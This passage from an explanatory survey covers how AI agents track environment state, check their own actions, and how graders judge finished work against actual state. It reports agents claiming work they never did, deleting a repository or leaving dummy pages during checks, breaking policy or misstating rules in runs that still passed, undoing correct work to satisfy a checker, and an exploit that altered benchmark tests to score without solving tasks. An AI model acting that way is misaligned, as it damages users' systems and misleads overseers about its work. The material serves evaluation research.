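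On the 30 tasks used to find the problems, GPT-4.1's state awareness failures in the file system fell from three to one. Its navigation failures in the medical setting, where it had often mistaken a partial history for a complete one, fell from ten to none. However, four medical tasks now failed because the agent ran out of its text allowance, and the medical tasks cost about 30% more because agents were reading records they used to miss.

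Across the five settings, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points. These gains reflect all the Aegis changes combined, including tools that sort results, enforce the airline's rules or run a likely next step in advance, so they are weak evidence of the effect of state reporting alone. The average gain was smaller on new tasks (7.0 points) than on the tasks that had guided the design (11.8 points).

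A state report helps only if the tool reads the state after the change. If the shop's form showed "Your address: 12 New Street" by copying what the agent had typed, that would be worse than "Thank you", because it would look like a reading of the account. A good reply would be "Current address: old. New address: awaiting validation." An agent can't make someone else's website do this, but its harness could reopen the account page after each submission and add the result to the prompt.

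This remedy helps agents that have lost track of their position or mistaken part of the data for all of it. It can also replace a stale reading with a current one, which stays accurate until something else changes. It doesn't help when an agent makes up the output of a tool it never called.

### What makes a check informative

A check is informative if its result is more likely when the action worked than when it failed, or the other way round. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

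odds after the check = odds before × P(result | action worked) / P(result | action failed)

If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, however carefully the agent reads the result. The table applies this to the address change, using the same invented figures as before. It assumes that the shop rejects one change in ten and that the account page is occasionally out of date.

| Check and result | Probability if the change worked | Probability if it failed | Chance that it worked, given the result |
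|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the "Thank you" page | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Reopen the account before validation and see the old address | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Reopen it after validation and see the new address | 95% | 1% | 99.9% |
| Reopen it after validation and see the old address | 5% | 99% | 31% |

Reopening the account is a useful check only after validation. When effects appear late, the agent has to know roughly how long to wait, or check later, before it does anything that depends on the change.

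Even a good check can mislead. When the account shows the old address, there is a 31% chance that the change worked and the page is out of date. Submitting the same address again does no harm, but an agent that repeated an order on such evidence would often buy the item twice. Before repeating an action that could do harm the second time, the agent should check again, preferably in a way that doesn't use the same cached copy.

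Checking everything would be slow and often isn't worth the time. Suppose there is a 10% risk of a mistake, and reopening the account would catch it 99% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worthwhile if it takes less than about a tenth of the time needed to fix the mistake. If a misdirected parcel would take an hour to sort out, the check could take almost six minutes. When a command fails once in 10,000 times and is easy to repeat, checking it is rarely worth even a few seconds.

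### Reminders, rechecks and separate reviewers

Coding agents seldom check an edit before making the next one. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents ran a recognizable checking command after only 6–14% of file-editing steps. They then compared 17 ways of getting agents to check more, using seven models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs).

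With an ordinary harness, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the average change in percentage points across the seven models.

| Method | Designs tested | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
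| The agent rechecks its own work at or near the end | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate model reviews the work | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The reviewer was Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the models it reviewed. It ran its own tests on the actual files and sent its findings back to the agent, but was not allowed to change the work. In two of the four designs, it also saw the agent's transcript. With the review and the agent's repairs included, the total cost was 1.00 to 1.25 times that of the ordinary harness. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to continue cost 1.48 to 1.76 times as much, because the more expensive main model did all the extra work.

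Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should use a separate reviewer instead of asking agents to recheck their own work at the end. The Terminal-Bench results support this well. The SWE-bench results depend heavily on one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which gained 14 to 21 points from review. Without it, review would still be cheaper but no more accurate, because the four reviewer designs would average gains of 1.9 to 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the best way of making agents recheck their own work.

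On Terminal-Bench, agents ran a command within two steps of 90–97% of the reminders that arrived as user messages after an edit, but some of those commands couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, Kimi K2.7 Code had to fix a document's layout by swapping words for permitted synonyms. It confirmed that the document compiled, but the document would have compiled with forbidden words too. In another, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster database query gave the same output as the original, but didn't test whether it was fast enough.

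Reviewers sometimes found real faults. MiniMax-M2.5 had written a pattern to extract dates from log lines that also contained an IP address, and the pattern passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer tried a line with the date before the address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent then fixed the pattern. In another task, the reviewer confirmed a fault, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had repaired it.

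Checks can also damage the environment. In a task to publish a website from a code repository, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the site, and the agent failed the task even though it tried to rebuild what it had deleted. In the same task, Kimi K2.7 Code published dummy pages as a test and left them in place. Both models had passed with the ordinary harness. A check that only reads the environment, or that runs on a copy, avoids this risk.

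Whether a reviewer should see the agent's transcript is less clear. On Terminal-Bench, reviewers who saw the full transcript produced gains of 8.4 to 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 to 6.9 for reviewers who saw only the task and the changes. On SWE-bench, neither approach was consistently better. People who compared games, charts and other visual work preferred the results when the reviewer hadn't seen the transcript. A reviewer can use the transcript to decide where to look, but may also pick up the agent's assumptions from it.

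The study measured solved tasks, not how accurately agents pictured their environment, so some of the gains must come from reviewers catching ordinary programming errors. But a reviewer that can open the files is well placed to catch work that an agent claimed but never did. In the Antigravity case, checking the disk would have shown that the two new files didn't exist. A reviewer can also replace an outdated reading with a current one, but it can't detect a rejection that hasn't happened yet.

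### Beliefs with labels: Agent-BRACE

An agent can also write down what it currently believes and act on that, instead of working it out from the whole history each time. Singh and colleagues do this in Agent-BRACE with two models, one that maintains the beliefs and another that chooses the actions.

After each action, the belief model combines what the agent has just observed, o_{t+1}, with its earlier belief, b_t, and the goal, G, to write a new belief:

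b_{t+1} = f(G, b_t, o_{t+1})

The action model then uses the goal, the new belief and the latest observation to choose the next step. Its prompt doesn't include the full history, so it stays about the same length throughout the task.

The belief is a list of short statements, each with one of seven labels:

| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it on this step |
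| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| Probable | It follows from the goal or a strong pattern |
| Possible | The agent hasn't looked, but has some reason to believe it |
| Unlikely | The agent looked nearby and found no support |
| Doubtful | There is evidence against it |
| Unknown | There is no evidence |

In the address example, the list after "Thank you" might include "The shop has received the form", labelled "confirmed", and "The account has the new address", labelled "probable". If the agent reopened the account and saw the old address, the belief model would replace the second statement. The labels also give some warning that a fact may be out of date, because a fact the agent saw several steps ago should no longer count as "confirmed".

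Singh and colleagues trained both models by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the action model only for completing the task. The belief model's reward also included a score for keeping up with new observations:

score = new facts added / (new facts added + new facts missed) × (1 − outdated statements / all statements)

Suppose an observation contains four new facts. If the belief model records three of them and leaves two outdated statements in a list of ten, it scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Another part of the reward compared the beliefs with the environment's true state, which is available in a game but usually not in real work.

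Agent-BRACE was tested mainly on text games involving quests, treasure hunts and cooking. With Qwen2.5-3B, it completed 72.8% of games on average, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained to act directly from its history. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%, but the directly trained model did better on the cooking games (75.5% against 69.0%). On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Agent-BRACE completed 30.7% and the directly trained model 27.9%.

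When the researchers replaced the labelled statements with an ordinary summary, success fell to 39.4% for the smaller model and 45.3% for the larger one. That comparison exaggerates the value of the labels, because the summarizing model received no joint training either. A version that kept the labels but froze the belief model reached 51.3% and 56.7%. The labels therefore seem to account for about 11 or 12 points of the gap, and training for the rest.

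The labels are only partly reliable. A language model judged at least 95% of "confirmed" statements true, which is what an agent most needs. The beliefs' Brier score, an average squared error, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over 14 steps. The paper describes this as increasingly good calibration, but the final score was still worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every statement a 50% probability. This is partly because the scoring treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero, when it ought to mean that the agent can't tell. More than half the statements labeled "unknown" were true.

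### Beliefs with open questions: Progression of States

Luo and colleagues use a similar idea in Progression of States, or PoS, but it needs no training and works with larger models. Its belief has four parts:

B_t = (W_t, G, Δ_t^E, Δ_t^A)

W_t describes the relevant parts of the environment, with a source and a confidence level for each statement. G is the goal. Δ_t^E lists what the agent still needs to find out, and Δ_t^A lists what it still needs to change. After "Thank you", the first list might contain "Has the shop accepted the new address?" and the second "Book the delivery". A summary such as "address updated" would lose the doubt about the address, but the first list keeps it as a question the agent still has to answer.

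One cycle works like this:

1. The agent picks a gap to work on and chooses an action using its current belief.
2. It receives the result and drafts an updated belief.
3. A component called the Belief Sentinel, which is another call to the same language model, looks for statements that contradict each other or lack support in the observations.
4. The agent corrects the draft and saves it as the new belief.

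PoS also looks for belief trapping, or action without progress. It examines the last eight updates and calculates a health score:

H = 1 − max over both kinds of gap [P × max(S, R)]

P is the share of the gaps open at the start of this period that stayed open throughout. S is the share of steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the agent returned to an earlier picture. PoS counts the agent as trapped when H is 0.25 or lower. If no gap closed and seven of the eight steps made no progress, H is 1 − 1 × 0.875 = 0.125. If half the gaps had closed, H would be about 0.56, and PoS wouldn't intervene.

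PoS then adds an instruction to the next prompt. The instruction depends on whether the agent is standing still, going in circles or making irrelevant changes, and on which kind of gap is blocking it. In one example, an agent investigating a slow inventory service couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for its database or was itself overloaded. The results of its log searches fitted both explanations, so PoS told it to find evidence that would distinguish them. After three more unproductive steps, the agent looked at processor activity and found the right cause.

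Luo and colleagues compared PoS with five other ways of managing the history, one of which was to keep all of it. The table shows success rates with Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Benchmark | Full history | Best of the five alternatives | PoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% |
| LOCA-Bench (office and data tasks) | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| RCA-100 (software failures) | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% |
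| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | 38.9% | 41.9% | 45.0% |

PoS also scored highest on all four benchmarks with Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, though its lead on ALFWorld shrank to 1.5 points with GLM-5.3, where the best alternative already scored 95.5%. The Sentinel seems to matter a lot for weaker models. Without it, Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 88.8% to 73.9% on ALFWorld, barely above the best alternative.

The main objection to PoS is that it uses so many tokens. On RCA-100, it used about 1.8 million per case, five times as many as an agent with the full history, and the Sentinel alone used 822,000. The comparison limited every method to the same number of actions but not the same number of tokens, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary agent would have done as well if it had used the extra tokens on a separate reviewer.

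Checking beliefs against observations directly addresses invented pictures, because a made-up tool result has no observation behind it. It helps less with misleading receipts, because the Sentinel reads the same "Thank you" as the agent and may accept "address updated" as a supported statement. The gap would then close and the health score would look fine while the parcel went to the old address. The trapping detector can also raise a false alarm when an agent is right to wait, for example while the shop validates a form.

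### Two other designs: FlowState and the Belief-State Engine

An explicit record doesn't have to use more resources. *FlowState* (Li, Li et al., 2026) stores preferences, observations and decisions as separate notes linked to the original tool results. The agent sees a short index and opens a note when it needs one. In the paper's example, a user books hotel A for $200 and later learns that hotel B now costs $160. The agent follows the link from its earlier decision to the cancellation terms, finds an $80 fee and keeps the booking, since switching would bring the total to $240.

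With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState raised the pass rate on simulated customer service from 58.0% to 78.0% for an airline and from 73.7% to 81.6% for a shop. It also used about 41% fewer tokens than an agent with the full history. But a saved note can go out of date, like anything else the agent has read. Li and colleagues warn that their system could carry outdated or incorrect assumptions into later decisions.

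The Belief-State Engine by Chattopadhayay and Halder uses ordinary software, instead of the language model, to apply the prediction and correction formulas for belief states. The model receives only the resulting probabilities. They tested it on a classic puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100.

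Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). If a second listen agrees, the probability that the door is safe rises to 97%, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average. GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games when it saw the probabilities. It did so in only 32 of 40 when it kept a belief in its own words, and in 32 of 40 when it kept none, because in both cases it opened a door on its first turn.

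This illustrates why an agent should sometimes check twice, but the evidence is thin. In a second set of 25 games with the same settings, the version with probabilities succeeded in only 21 (84%). The paper's abstract claims better results on a larger task that simulated an attack on a computer network, but the differences in score were too small to distinguish from chance, and the version with its belief in words had the highest average. The engine must also be given, in advance, how likely each action is to fail and what the agent would then see. Few developers could supply those figures for an unfamiliar website.

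### Version checks

Even if an agent reads its environment correctly, someone else can change it before the agent acts. For a single file or record, a version check prevents the agent from overwriting that change. The agent receives a version number, say 7, when it reads a file. When it writes, it asks the system to save its change only if the file is still at version 7. The system compares the numbers and saves the change as one operation, so no one can alter the file between the two steps. If a colleague has already saved version 8, the system refuses the write, and the agent has to read the file again.

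Some coding tools also refuse to edit a file that the agent hasn't opened. This keeps the agent from editing a file whose contents it has only imagined, while the version check catches a picture that is out of date. Neither rule ensures that the agent understood what it read.

Handling refusals takes time, and slower agents get more of them. If colleagues change a file at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and the agent takes a minute between reading and writing, the system will refuse about one write in ten. Some of these refusals are unnecessary, as with the audit note in the dataset example. Checking only the fields the agent relied on would avoid this, but someone has to specify which fields those are.

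A version check also protects only the record it covers. In the address example, the delivery booking depends on the customer's account. Checking the booking's version wouldn't reveal that the address had changed or that the shop had rejected it. The booking system would need a condition about the account, such as "only if the registered address is 12 New Street".

### Transactions and actions that can't be undone

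A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the address change and the delivery booking were one transaction, the shop would validate the address before completing either. If it rejected the postcode, it wouldn't book the delivery either, and the agent would get a clear error instead of leaving the task half-finished.

This works well inside a single database. It's much harder across companies, because a shop and a courier rarely let an outside agent hold both their systems open while it decides. The usual substitute is a second action that compensates for the first, such as cancelling the delivery if the address turns out to be wrong. The agent can only compensate for a failure it finds out about, so it still needs an informative check. Compensation may also be incomplete, since the courier could charge a fee or have already sent the parcel.

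The effects of some actions can't be undone. In the password case, the agent could delete its message to Mike Chen, but it couldn't make him forget Mark Johnson's password. An agent should therefore leave such actions until last, after it has checked everything they depend on. In the delivery case, the agent should wait until the shop has validated the address. If the wait is too long, it can ask the customer whether to risk going ahead sooner.

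When a reply times out, the agent can't tell whether the system saved its change, and trying again could repeat the change, for example by placing a second order. If the agent attaches a unique identifier to each request and reuses it when retrying, the system can recognize the duplicate and return the original result instead. This also helps when the system reports a failure even though it saved the change.

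### Restoring the environment and the history together

When a task has gone badly wrong, returning to an earlier point can be easier than repairing the damage, but the harness has to restore both the environment and the history. If it restores only the files, the agent's prompt still describes edits that no longer exist. If it restores only the history, the edits remain on disk but the agent has no record of them. This kind of mismatch made agents do worse in the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues.

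A harness can avoid the mismatch by saving a copy of the files and marking the matching point in the history before each risky step. Such a copy would have let Qwen3.7-Max recover the repository it deleted during its test. After restoring the files and history to that point, the harness should add a short note about what failed, because an agent with no record of its earlier error is more likely to repeat it.

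A saved copy covers only what the harness controls. Restoring it can bring back a deleted file but can't unsend an email or cancel an order in another company's system. If the harness returns to a point before the agent sent an email, the restored history will show the email as unsent, and the agent may send it again. The harness therefore has to keep a separate list of every action that reached the outside world and show it to the agent after each restoration.

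## How can finished work be graded against the actual state?

A grader that checks the customer's account can catch the address mistake, which doesn't show in the transcript. The grader can be a program that compares the account with the expected result, or a language model that looks at the account and judges whether the task was done correctly.

### Comparing the final state with the required one

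In τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, a program compares the database at the end of the run with the one that the customer's request, such as returning a lamp, should have produced. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the two must match strictly. The table shows how such a check would treat three invented runs.

| Record | Required | Agent returned the chair | Agent returned nothing | Agent returned the lamp and cancelled another order |
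|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Return requested | Delivered | Delivered | Return requested |
| Chair | Delivered | Return requested | Delivered | Delivered |
| Other order | Pending | Pending | Pending | Cancelled |
| Verdict | | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The agent's messages don't affect this comparison, but a separate check covers what it had to tell the customer.

The phone company's tasks work differently. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, build each one from small functions that change or read the data. One task might run like this:

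1. A set-up function turns on airplane mode on a simulated phone, which cuts off its service.
2. The agent has to work out the cause and ask the simulated customer to turn airplane mode off.
3. After the conversation, an assertion function reads the phone's service status. The run passes if the status is "connected".

Before a task goes into the benchmark, software applies the known solution and confirms that every assertion passes. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last step of the solution, which rules out a check that would pass whatever the agent did.

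AppWorld also uses assertions. *ProST* (2025) describes them as several hand-written conditions that the final database must meet.

Assertions and full comparisons lead to different grading errors. If the agent restored the phone's service but also switched the customer to a more expensive plan, the assertion about service would still pass. A full comparison would catch the new plan, but it would also fail a run because of a harmless difference the task's author hadn't foreseen.

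### Checkers written by language models

Writing these checks by hand is slow, and most real requests come without a check. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a checking program for each task. The coding agent sees the task and the starting environment, but not a correct solution or any of the attempts to be graded.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent: a list of the evidence the checker will receive, a searchable library of rules from fields such as airlines and finance, and nine short principles for writing checks. For τ²-bench, the evidence is the conversation and the database before and after it. If comparing the database before and after can settle whether the agent met a requirement, the checker must go by that comparison, whatever was said in the conversation. The checker uses the conversation only for things the database can't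 show. If no evidence bears on a requirement, the checker must mark it as unchecked.

In one run, the database contained no record of an identity check, but the customer had mentioned a date of birth. A checker written by the ordinary coding agent counted the date of birth as proof of the identity check and passed the run. The Veritas checker relied on the database and failed the run.

On τ²-bench, the Veritas checkers matched the benchmark's own verdicts with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model reached 0.73. The rule that gives priority to the state probably explains little of Veritas's performance, because kappa fell only to 0.73 when Zhang and colleagues removed the whole evidence list, which includes that rule. Kappa fell to 0.47 without the rule library and to 0.25 without the writing principles.

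The checkers erred mainly by being too strict. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the solutions known to be correct. The researchers made most of the attempts themselves, for example by cutting a correct solution short, and real agents' mistakes may be harder to judge.

*OpenComputer* applies generated checkers to 33 desktop applications. Depending on the application, a checker reads a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. This lets it catch errors that are almost invisible on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Catching such errors is a large part of why the checkers matched human judgments more often than a screenshot judge did.

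Before repairs, the checkers agreed with people about 85% of the time, only about six percentage points more than the screenshot judge's 79%. To find faulty checkers, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each checker's verdict with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong in 76 of these. An automatic process fixed 68 of the 76, and agreement with people rose to about 94%. The process can't find an error that the checker and the language model share.

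*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with a model judge as graders of an agent's work. The tasks used copies of four web services, including Slack and the project tracker Linear. Both graders could query the same service state before and after the agent's work, so neither depended on the agent's account of what it had done. DeepSeek Flash wrote the programs and acted as the judge.

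On a set of deliberately introduced faults in tasks about collections of items, the programs accepted 3.5% of failures and the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of valid results, compared with 98.6% for the judge. Here is what those rates would mean for 1,000 runs of which 100 had failed:

| | Generated program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted | 4 | 32 |
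| Good runs rejected | 200 | 13 |
| Share of accepted runs that had failed | 0.5% | 3.4% |

The program would suit a company that can tolerate redoing good work but can't let a bad payment through. For most other work, 200 needless rejections would be a serious drawback. The judge also did better on the results that agents produced in ordinary runs of the tasks. It scored 99.0% and the programs 92.1%, where the score is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. The judge's high error rate on collections shows that a model can overlook one missing item even when it has access to the state.

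Checkers can also rely on outdated information. One instruction was to assign a garden plot to someone and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" when a model wrote the checker, and the checker stored this word instead of reading the status at the start of each run. When the plot started as "Dormant" in a later run, the checker rejected the correct result and accepted one in which the agent had wrongly changed the status to "Active". Such errors were fairly rare. Of 89 Flash checkers that judged every original case correctly, 83 also did so after the researchers changed the starting data in a way that mattered.

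A wrong rejection can lower a score and also lead an agent to undo correct work. In another task, the agent had correctly assigned two issues to the current Backend team. The checker still checked for the old team, so it rejected the work, and the agent received a general message that the work hadn't been accepted. The agent then moved the issues to the old team, and the checker passed them.

### Models that inspect the result

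A language model grader can accept a valid result that nobody anticipated, but these graders differ widely in what they can inspect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which reads recorded screenshots, the agent's actions and its final answer, but doesn't open the application.

The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, it takes precedence. The verifier also checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart.

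The researchers compared the Universal Verifier with two older graders, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They also gave the older graders the newer model that the Universal Verifier used. Each table cell lists the figure for the 140 runs first, then the figure for the 106.

| Grader | Model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
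|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

In its headline comparison, the paper reports a false-positive rate near zero for the Universal Verifier, against at least 45% and 22% for the older graders. Much of that difference comes from the newer model, which alone cut WebVoyager's rate on the first set from 45% to 10%. The design still seems to matter, because the Universal Verifier passed far fewer failures than the upgraded graders on the second set. The 8% rate is probably the better guide to new work, since the researchers used the first set while developing the system.

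Because of this caution, the Universal Verifier marked nearly a third of successful runs as failures. It is also limited to what screenshots show, so in the address example it couldn't check what the account contained.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader tools to read saved application data and files. In one example, an agent had to prepare a budget workbook. The grader first checked only for the expected labels and headings. After its instructions were updated, it read the expense and revenue cells, which show whether the totals are right.

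The grader's findings help choose among several attempts and revise the instructions for both the agent and the grader. On 600 office tasks, the selected attempts passed 37.0% of the time with active inspection and 34.3% without it. On a set of banking tasks, the gain was 3.5 points. Both gains are modest, and the office results varied by nearly two points from run to run.

To isolate the choice of attempts, Lin and colleagues separately tested the grader's original and revised instructions on the same six attempts at each office task. With the revised instructions, the grader chose a passing attempt 4.6 percentage points more often. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the grader accepts failed work, so a direct comparison with the Universal Verifier isn't possible.

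The grader made mistakes even with access to the data. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an attempt that had failed. In a sales task, the agent claimed that a service was unavailable, and the grader at first accepted this without trying the service.

The graders in these studies therefore have quite different views of the environment:

| Grader | Reads application state or files? | Also reads the transcript? | What decides |
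|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench checks | Yes | For some tasks | A program |
| AppWorld checks | Yes | No | A program |
| Veritas | Yes | On τ²-bench | A program written by a model |
| OpenComputer | Yes | No | A program written by a model |
| AgentProofBench programs | Yes, before and after | No | A program written by a model |
| Universal Verifier | No, only recorded screenshots | Yes | A model |
| Verify by Doing | Yes | Yes | A model |

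### Transcript and state judges compared

Comparing these systems can't show how much the evidence itself matters, because they also differ in their models, tasks and instructions. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) kept the model and the definition of harm the same and changed only what the judge could see. One judge read the transcript, while another had tools for reading the environment but no transcript. The researchers tested both on runs in which an agent might have caused harm.

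Both judges gave a verdict on 127 runs with confirmed harm:

| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript judge caught it** | 66 | 10 |
| **Transcript judge missed it** | 33 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge caught 78%, and the two together caught 86%. Although the state judge caught more, it missed ten harms that the transcript judge caught. In most of those ten, the harm lay in what the agent agreed to do, and the environment was unchanged afterwards.

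The state judge raised more false alarms than the transcript judge, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6. Together, the two judges flagged 15 different runs. All 86 came from one of the three test sets, and on that set the state judge also caught slightly fewer harms (64% against 67%). Its overall lead in catching harms comes from the other two sets. On one of those, it often gave no verdict, and the comparison excludes those runs.

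False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 were harmful and the study's rates held. If a flag from either judge were enough, the two together would catch about nine of the ten harmful runs but also flag about 170 harmless ones. The transcript judge alone would catch six and flag about 70 harmless ones.

Giving one judge both kinds of evidence would reduce the cost. When Setia and colleagues tried this, the combined judge caught fewer harms than the two separate judges did between them in all three sets, although two of the differences were only one or two runs. It also made an average of only 7.4 calls to gather evidence, compared with 18.5 for the judge without a transcript on the same 150 runs. A model seems less inclined to investigate when it already has an account of events.

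Keeping the verdicts separate also lets disagreements mark runs for human review. On the set with harmless runs, the two judges agreed 84% of the time. Their shared verdict was wrong in 15% of those cases, compared with an error rate of 20% across all runs when a flag from either judge was enough to count a run as harmful. This reduction is useful, but it leaves many mistakes that both judges make.

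### Correct results reached the wrong way

A run may leave the database correct even though the agent broke the rules. For example, an agent might change the address on an account without confirming who is asking. If the request came from the real customer, the final state is the same as it would be after a proper identity check, unless the system records such checks.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. They looked at airline and shop tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and had GPT-5 read the transcripts of runs that the benchmark had passed. A run kept its pass only if it met six further conditions:

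- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- Its statements about that policy were accurate.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its actions.
- It reported data such as prices correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The table shows the share of benchmark successes that broke at least one condition, worked out from the published success rates.

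| Agent | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% |

These figures cover more than forbidden or otherwise non-compliant actions, which made up 24% to 35% of the violations in the airline runs, depending on the model. Many of the rest were false statements, for example about a refund rule. Telling a customer the wrong rule is a real failure, but it differs from issuing a refund without authority.

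Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline cases that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 94–95% of them. They didn't check runs it hadn't flagged, so the check doesn't show how many corrupt successes GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, which might have made its own figures look better.

A corrupt success passes the state check, but its transcript contains a fault. The false successes that Advani counted look fine in the transcript but fail the state check, so no run can be both. Replacing transcript grading with state checks would catch false successes but miss corrupt ones.

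### Gaps in state checks

A check also depends on its author's idea of an acceptable result. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks where a written criterion allowed an alternative solution, but the database comparison failed it for making any change to the database. They also found runs that passed by accident. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out. The run still passed if the expected final database was the same as the starting one.

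Expert review doesn't catch all such problems. Zhang and colleagues recount in *Veritas* that developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed, but a later audit found 26 whose tests still accepted wrong fixes. A check can miss harmful alternatives in the same way when its author has thought of only one place to look.

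An agent may also be able to change the checker's evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a task. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and the scores relied on their output. A state check therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't write to.

Some results leave little or nothing for a program to check. *OpenComputer* set aside 17 tasks because no program could fully check them. A diagram's file, for instance, may list two boxes and an arrow without showing whether the arrow appears to connect them, so a screenshot is better evidence than the application's data. An agent may also give a customer wrong advice, such as an incorrect refund amount, without changing the database.

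Graders face the same timing problem as agents, because a grader that checks before the shop rejects the address will miss the rejection. A grader also needs a copy of the starting state to recognise a deletion, because the final state alone doesn't show whether a missing file was ever there.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the agent did, said and was shown, and which checks it skipped | Whether its actions had their intended effect |
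| Screenshots | What the screen showed, including layout | Data that wasn't on screen, or whether the page was accurate |
| Final state | Whether the required data is there when the grader looks | How it got there, what the agent told people, or what will change later |
| State before and after | What changed during the task | Who made each change, if others were working there too, or whether the agent followed the rules |

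In the address task, the grader could not check everything by looking at the account, even at the right time. It would need the transcript to tell whether the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, and it would have to wait for the courier's delivery record to know where the parcel ended up.
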